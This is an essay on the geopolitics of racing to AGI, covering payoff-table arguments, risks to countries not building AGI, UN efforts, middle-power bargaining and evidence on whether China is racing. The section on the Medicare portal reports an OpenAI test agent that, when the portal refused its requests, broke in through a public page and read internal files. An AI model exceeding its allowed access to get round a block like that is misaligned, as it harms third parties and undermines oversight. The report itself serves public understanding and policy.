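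Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. They point out that officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of such a war at between one in three and even, as Katzke and Futerman note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version of their argument published by AI Frontiers.

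The second danger is loss of control. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also give developers very little time to find out what was wrong with the system, so the danger increases with the speed of the change that supporters of the race are counting on.

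Even a project that avoided both dangers would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it. The authors doubt that American democracy would survive this, particularly because a race would require those people to work fast and in secret, without consulting the public.

A supporter of the race could avoid the trap by dropping the claim that the advantage would be decisive. AI might bring large gains in wealth and military strength without letting one country dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman would agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But in that case coming second would be survivable, and taking extreme risks to come first would be much harder to justify.

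### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Two of the authors of the paper on three risks had argued earlier that racing is against every country's interests, including the likely winner's. In that paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AI might kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AGI takes power from people.
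- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another, until they cause a general collapse.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back.

Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the objections to racing. Even if Tegmark is wrong and engineers learn to control AGI in time, a race still leaves less time to negotiate with rivals, pass laws and adapt institutions. More computing power can't speed up that work very much.

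Rendall and colleagues group the dangers into three: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. The United States might frighten China into racing and then lose to it. War could start by miscalculation, because AI is hard to count, so each side might enter a crisis believing it was stronger. A race would also encourage armed forces to automate more of their decisions, leaving officials less time to correct a mistake.

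Supporters of racing reasonably argue that slowing AI down also slows alignment research, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this, but answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They therefore expect less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

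Safety tests also lose much of their value if nobody can act on the results. A company may discover that its next model would be dangerous, but the discovery makes little difference if the company would lose too much by stopping.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to show how their arguments change the decision to race. The table below combines these tables and gives the value of each outcome to one state. They stress that only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

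| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The view of those who favour racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After adding the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner can dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. The argument that a race is dangerous lowers the value of a joint race to 1, but the order of the payoffs stays the same. Racing can therefore be each side's best choice even if it is much more dangerous than its supporters admit.

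In the third row, the authors lower the value of racing alone because a leader might not be able to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. Spies might steal the leader's models, or the rival might sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint. The authors conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if "dominant" means strictly dominant. But a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and it gains if its rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

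The decisive change is in the last row, where the payoff for joint restraint rises from 3 to 5. The stated reason for the increase is the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. A state now does better to hold back if its rival does too, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game. If the numbers are treated as real amounts, holding back is the better choice once a state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

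Someone who favours racing can reject that increase. An American official who thinks China would use a period of restraint to catch up, or who sees little value in working with Chinese scientists, would leave joint restraint at 3. The tables show which beliefs would justify restraint, but not that a government should hold them. A joint race also remains an equilibrium in the last row, as in any trust game.

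The paper mentions a possibility that would strengthen its case but leaves it out of the tables. Human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, so a race between both nations could be worse than being left behind. If so in the last row, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. This is close to Tegmark's view.

### How likely is likely enough?

A small chance of losing control isn't enough to make the race a suicide race. A government might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe if it thought the alternative was permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship, but accepting a 50% risk would be much harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely a misaligned superintelligence is.

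Opponents of racing answer that the probability of catastrophe needn't be high, because the loss would be total and permanent. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races, and find that a joint pause can serve both states' interests if each considers the catastrophe bad enough. They concede, however, that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Supporters of racing can also argue from permanence. Aschenbrenner fears a totalitarian regime that never ends.

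Tegmark argues that even people who fear tyranny more than extinction have no reason to build something nobody can control. The United States and China could both develop powerful tools instead, and nuclear deterrence would continue to protect each from conquest by the other. This is a good argument for restraint by both countries, but it is less persuasive to an American who thinks China will build AGI anyway and might manage to control it.

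### What leaders believe

Governments act on risks they believe are real. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing, citing a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Polls and open letters can pressure politicians, especially in a democracy, but they are poor evidence of what Trump or Xi Jinping privately thinks. Trump describes an arms race when he says that "whoever wins AI, wins".

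The doubts that make a preventive war less likely also weaken the reason for restraint. An official who regards superintelligence as science fiction will neither bomb a data centre nor sign a treaty to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that governments are well informed. That is fair when they criticise an argument for racing that assumes the same, but it can't be used to predict how actual governments will behave.

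Leaders might also believe in the danger and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from a 2025 paper on superintelligence and national security by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red", and officials who think that way about AI might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

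One response is to begin with measures that sceptics can accept. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials could see that a stolen Soviet warhead would endanger them too, whether or not they trusted the Soviet government.

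The comparison is limited because a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Sharing such methods would make a race less dangerous but wouldn't stop it.

### An overconfident rival

If both governments were sure that AGI would escape control, neither would have anything to gain by cheating on an agreement. But each would also have to know that the other was sure. Suppose Washington is convinced that AGI can't be controlled, while a few officials in Beijing think their engineers have found a way. China might then break the agreement. American restraint would not prevent disaster if those officials were wrong, and it would be a mistake if they were right, because the United States would face a rival with a working AGI.

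National safety standards don't remove this fear. If a Chinese law stopped Alibaba from building AGI, the American government still wouldn't know whether China had a secret military project, and the Chinese government would have the same doubt about the United States. Tegmark's first stage may not require trust, but a government would want to see more than the other side's laws before it gave up AGI for decades.

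Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's. A country that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so may cause the rival to race too. A country that holds back can still use inspections, sanctions and offers of cooperation to make cheating less attractive. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether those methods would work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist.

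They also consider a harsher method, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each side would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, first through covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If the threat were credible, a country could hold back without being overtaken and without having to trust anyone.

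Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether governments should try to deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that make easy targets, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently. A government might also bomb a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside. And the threat works only if a government already believes that its rival sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or decisive, and would therefore carry out the threat.

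## Why countries that are not building AGI want a say

An AGI that escaped control, or a war fought to stop one, could do great harm in countries that had no part in building it. Most countries are in that position. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Those countries face much the same danger as the builders but are less likely to gain from AGI, so they have reason to object to risks that a builder would accept.

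### The same danger for a smaller prize

Imagine ten countries of equal size, only one of which is building AGI. If it succeeds, it gains 25, and each of the others gains 2 from cheaper goods and new medicines. If it loses control of the AGI, every country loses 100. Suppose the chance of that is 10%.

| | The builder | Each bystander | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain if nothing goes wrong** | 25 | 2 | 43 |
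| **Loss in a disaster** | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Average result at a 10% risk** | +12.5 | −8.2 | −61.3 |
| **Highest risk worth taking** | 20% | about 2% | about 4% |

The builder has a 90% chance of gaining 25 and a 10% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 12.5, so it goes ahead. A bystander faces the same 10% chance of losing 100 but would gain only 2 if the gamble succeeded, so it loses 8.2 on average. A country breaks even when the risk equals its possible gain divided by the sum of its possible gain and loss, which is 20% (25/125) for the builder and about 2% (2/102) for a bystander. If the risk is between about 4% and 20%, the builder goes ahead even though the ten countries together would do better if it stopped.

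Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. Governments often make whoever causes the harm pay for it, as when a factory poisons a river. Nobody could collect damages after a permanent loss of control over AGI, so other countries would need some influence over the risk beforehand. If the builder were certain to lose control, as Tegmark argues, its own interest would be enough to stop it. Other countries have most to fear from a builder that thinks it has a fairly good chance of keeping control, because it may go ahead.

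These figures are invented, and the result depends on how unequally the gains are shared. If every bystander also gained 25, they would all accept a 20% risk. Forecasts of what poorer countries would gain differ widely. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could bring them a century of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects a much smaller gain, about 4% added to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right circumstances.

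Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, fears that other countries could fall far behind even if AGI works as intended. It gives the example of a world in which the United States produces 99% of all output. A country that expected to end up poorer or subordinate would have no reason to accept any risk.

Many leaders outside the United States and China complain about their countries' share in AI as much as about its dangers. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. A government with that worry may want more AI sooner, and might oppose a pause that preserved the American and Chinese lead.

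### The Medicare portal

A small accident in Australia showed how little a country that is not building AGI may know about the risks it faces. In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

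When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

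The warning took much longer than the break-in:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs. |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public. |
| **11 September** | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email. |
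| **15 September** | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| **24 September** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who is in New York, announces it. |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and it knew what had happened for about a month of that time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Australian government was also slow. Its vulnerable server stayed online for five days after the email arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

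Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set up a taskforce. The taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether existing law fits incidents of this kind, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but hacking laws usually require that somebody intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend.

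Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans an AI safety law in 2027. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but it means that organisations with no part in building the agent must pay to defend themselves against an American company's product.

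Australia can fine a company or restrict its business there, but it can't inspect a model in California or order the company to stop an internal test. Even so, it has advantages many countries lack, including a signals intelligence agency that could help investigate. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, even advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and some may have had no other way of finding out.

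### What bystanders have tried at the UN

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

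The General Assembly had already created two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from every region, who serve for three years and do not represent governments or companies. Its preliminary report, in July 2026, concluded that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A fuller report should follow in 2027. The panel can give a small country's diplomats evidence that doesn't come from an AI company, but it can't require any company to hand over a model.

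The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for political talks. Governments first met in Geneva that July, and the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, recorded afterwards that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. They must also lead negotiations on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review in September 2027.

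The Stimson Center, an American think tank, complains that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Governments may indeed spend most of a year just agreeing on priorities.

France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a briefing on 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk of losing control of them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both would have helped Australia. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

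The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to share good practice and develop their own expertise. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation. China gives up little by supporting cooperation while the United States is certain to refuse. Either country can also veto any binding decision by the Council.

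*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) offers civil aviation as a more hopeful precedent. In 1944 governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework and contributed to a steep fall in accidents. But every government could withhold access to its airspace, because an airline needs a country's permission to enter it, whereas OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare server without permission from anyone in Australia.

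### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers are countries with considerable wealth or influence that are not superpowers. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve some independence. A few supply things the builders need. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips.

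Forethought proposes that friendly democracies bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China. They would supply chips, build data centres for American companies, buy a lot of AI and invest in the firms that make it. In return they would demand the same commercial access to the best models as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

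Later, these countries might insist on kill switches in American data centres, which they could use if the United States broke the bargain. They would also ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries. Forethought admits that this promise would be extremely hard to verify. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean handing military and political power to AI.

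The plan is mainly a defence against American domination. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because the middle powers would be helping one side win the race, and their threat to change sides would give the United States another reason to hurry. Forethought itself lists war and extreme competition among the possible harms of a world with more strong powers. But it also thinks such countries could press the builders to slow down.

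A more confrontational plan would have middle powers unite against the race without waiting for either superpower. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and refuse to import AI services from them. Penalties would increase as a country got closer to superintelligence, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

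The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least a fifth of both the world's output and its population, so that the first countries to sign would not have to face a superpower alone. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million people, about half the number needed, so India or a large group of developing countries would have to join. Many developing countries want easier access to AI.

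### Whether the builders can ignore them

The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations already depend dangerously on the United States and China, and that the two countries' dominance of AI will make this worse. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the United States could pressure a coalition's members one at a time until some gave way.

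Many of the countries with something to withhold have also promised to cooperate with Washington. On 15 November 2026, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Australia signed less than two months after Albanese complained to Altman. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

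A supplier can still attach conditions to its help, and a builder could accept some of them easily. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney and endorsed compulsory reporting, presumably in part because it wants to keep doing business in Australia. Reporting incidents quickly is a small burden for a company, but no middle power has yet shown that it could get one to give up AGI, the prize it is competing for. Forethought warns that these countries' bargaining position will weaken as the United States pulls further ahead, so a government that waits for a worse accident may have less to offer.

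### Many states or two

A large forum could make a deal between the United States and China harder to reach. Each extra government brings its own demands, and a dispute about sharing the benefits of AI could delay an agreement on safety. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so tying a bilateral deal to the UN might lose his support. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a similar choice. It judges a coalition of democracies more feasible than a UN-led project and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

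*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Critics object that if both countries held back, a third could overtake them. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and his co-authors work, replies that not every country would have to join if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such a coalition would need several middle powers, but not most of the UN's members.

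A deal between only the United States and China could also leave other countries unprotected. Washington and Beijing have discussed warning each other about serious AI incidents, and the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country. That trigger would not cover an American agent that gained unauthorised access to a server in Australia.

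Other countries can also give the United States and China somewhere to meet. Brakel (2024) recalls in *Panda vs. Eagle* that American and Chinese representatives shared a stage at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI. They might have done so without the summit, but Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, reasonably suggests that meetings of technical experts can provide neutral ground.

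The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came from both pressure by countries without nuclear weapons and negotiation between the superpowers. Ireland began pressing the UN to act in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated a draft between themselves and presented identical texts in 1967. Other countries then won changes, including a promise of negotiations on disarmament, before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The superpowers could agree because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and both kept their own arsenals. Countries not building AGI that want the United States and China to give it up are asking for a much larger sacrifice.

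## Whether China is racing for AGI

Supporters of the race and supporters of a treaty both usually assume that the Chinese government is hurrying to build AGI. Several scholars and analysts think this assumption comes more from Washington and Silicon Valley than from Beijing. They accept that China wants to be strong in AI, but doubt that it is trying to reach AGI first and dominate the world with it. They also worry that American talk of such a race could start one.

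The question is hard to answer partly because people in China use "AGI" in different ways. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that uses the term as a marketing slogan and jokes about being "all about bubbles". The country's scientists, its companies and the Communist Party mean something more serious by it, but they don't all want the same thing.

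### The race as an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has made the sceptics' case for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the rhetoric of a race carried its own risks, including corner-cutting on safety and conflict between states. In a later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He considers it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely (cited in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*), but argues that China isn't pursuing that advantage.

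In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how technology companies had used the story of an AI race with China, and one of them presents the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules.

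The claim that China is racing could be true even though it suits the people who make it. People who want the two countries to cooperate also have a reason to believe that China isn't racing. The lobbying helps to explain why the claim spread, but only evidence from China can settle whether it is accurate.

Rendall and colleagues find little evidence of a race. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has been inconsistent too, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the AGI race as one between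 American companies.

### How talk of a race could start one

A security dilemma can also begin with a mistake. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China has a crash programme to build AGI, so they restrict chip exports and remove rules that slow their own companies. Chinese officials know that they have no such programme, so they take the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back. They spend heavily on domestic chips and direct computing power to their best companies. The Americans now see something very like the programme they imagined, and conclude that they were right.

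Americans made this kind of mistake about the "missile gap" in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, favoured the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election.

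The missile gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Kennedy had already accelerated the American programme, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now publicly exposed as the weaker side, also built quickly, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

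The false alarm probably made the arms race faster and larger than it would otherwise have been, though it didn't start it. Soviet leaders wanted missiles anyway, and their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis gave them another reason to build more. The American error was also easier to correct than an error about China would be, because satellites could photograph launchers. A photograph of a data centre can't show whether its owner is trying to build AGI or to rent out computing power.

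Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, thinks a similar process has begun in AI. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, he wrote that the AGI arms race appears to be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He notes that China answered American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and that Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

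In these examples, China was responding more to American policy than to American talk. The Biden administration justified its chip controls largely by citing military uses, and Beijing would have resented the controls even if nobody in Washington had mentioned AGI. The best evidence that the talk itself matters is anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

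Triolo also describes what a real race would look like. If either government believed the other was pulling ahead, it might give one or two companies priority access to advanced chips. In China the decision would probably involve the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that approves AI data centres.

### What the party-state says

China's main AI policy is the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. As Transformer points out, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for adoption, with smart devices, AI agents and similar products expected to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the party newspaper *People's Daily*, the planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way has less reason to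 panic about coming second, because a country can benefit enormously from electricity without being the first to generate it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) interprets the same initiative differently. It argues that Beijing sees controlling general intelligence and spreading AI through the economy as mutually supporting goals, and that the state is mobilising its institutions, leading laboratories and companies. The two goals plausibly do support each other, since wide use of AI brings in the revenue and data that developers need. But adoption targets are weak evidence that China is rushing to build AGI.

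The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is better evidence for Jamestown's view. It calls for exploring pathways towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". Transformer considers the plan's wording cautious. But Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists "general-purpose large models" separately, so here the term must mean something more ambitious. In CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Georgetown University analysts Hannas and Chang put confusion about this term first in their list of misconceptions.

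Qian makes the stronger argument about the word, but AGI is a small part of the plan. The goal doesn't appear in the executive summary, and the plan's verb for it is "explore". She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will soon transform the world. She also shows how the idea reaches China's top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI will have to act in the world as well as process data, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping.

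Xi gave a rare public speech on AI in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Specialists' responses in DigiChina's *Forum* suggest that he wants both safety and rapid development. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was the first known time he had referred to "loss of control" in a passage specifically about AI. She cautions that he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release, but also expects China to compete vigorously.

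Xi repeated his support for open-source AI, which fits badly with a race for a decisive advantage because China's rivals can download open models too. But a government could still keep its best systems secret while companies gave away the rest. Schaefer gives a commercial and diplomatic reason for the policy, saying it encourages other countries to depend on Chinese technology. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models, though it is unclear whether the government is worried about dangerous AI or about losing technology to competitors.

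### What the companies say and do

Chinese companies speak about AGI much more openly than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2025 that his laboratory was betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The heads of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and MiniMax have described their own routes. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further and set out a roadmap to superintelligence.

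The American Enterprise Institute treated Wu's roadmap as a reason not to halt. Wu gave the speech in September 2025, so it could not have been a response to the Statement on Superintelligence that October, though Roussel and colleagues date it to shortly after the Statement. Alibaba had announced the $53 billion budget in February 2025, as three years of spending on cloud computing and AI infrastructure, much of which it rents to customers. The company would need most of those data centres even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

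Such announcements may be exaggerated, as Khrushchev's was when he said the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages. Executives want to impress investors, and Qian notes that Zhipu's Zhang Peng described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But she finds similar ideas among academics and state-backed researchers, who aren't selling shares.

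Many of these scientists expect a slower route to AGI than American laboratories do. Zhang Bo, who pioneered Chinese research on "embodied AI" (AI with a physical body), foresees three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots learn from the physical world. Qian observes that this theory suits a country with many factories and a shortage of advanced chips. Collecting experience with robots also takes much longer than letting a program rewrite its own code.

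Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This definition is close to what most researchers elsewhere mean by AGI, though sceptics about the race may find its modesty reassuring. A company could build a system that does most human work, and lose control of it, without believing it was building a godlike machine.

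Chinese laboratories' work may also look more like a race than their public statements do. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and used records of its agents' work to train its models. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, although Qian thinks most technical readers would recognise an attempt at it. These are the developers' own claims, and writing code is far from doing all the work of research. But they suggest that a laboratory may be pursuing AGI even if it rarely uses the word.

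### What the money and chips show

Spending provides the strongest evidence that China isn't matching the American effort. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, Transformer reports, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba's budget is about $18 billion a year, whereas American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into a single project, which it would probably have to do if it wanted to build AGI the American way.

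Yet a country that badly wanted to race but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less on data centres. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with early export rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents those models as the result of developers adapting to the controls by making better use of the chips they could get. Low spending is therefore better evidence of what China can do now than of what it wants to do.

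The state has put large sums into removing that constraint. The third phase of its main chip investment fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. However, the chip fund dates from 2014, long before AGI was a political issue, and China also needs its own chips for cars, phones and weapons. The money would make it easier for China to race for AGI later, but it doesn't prove that China has started.

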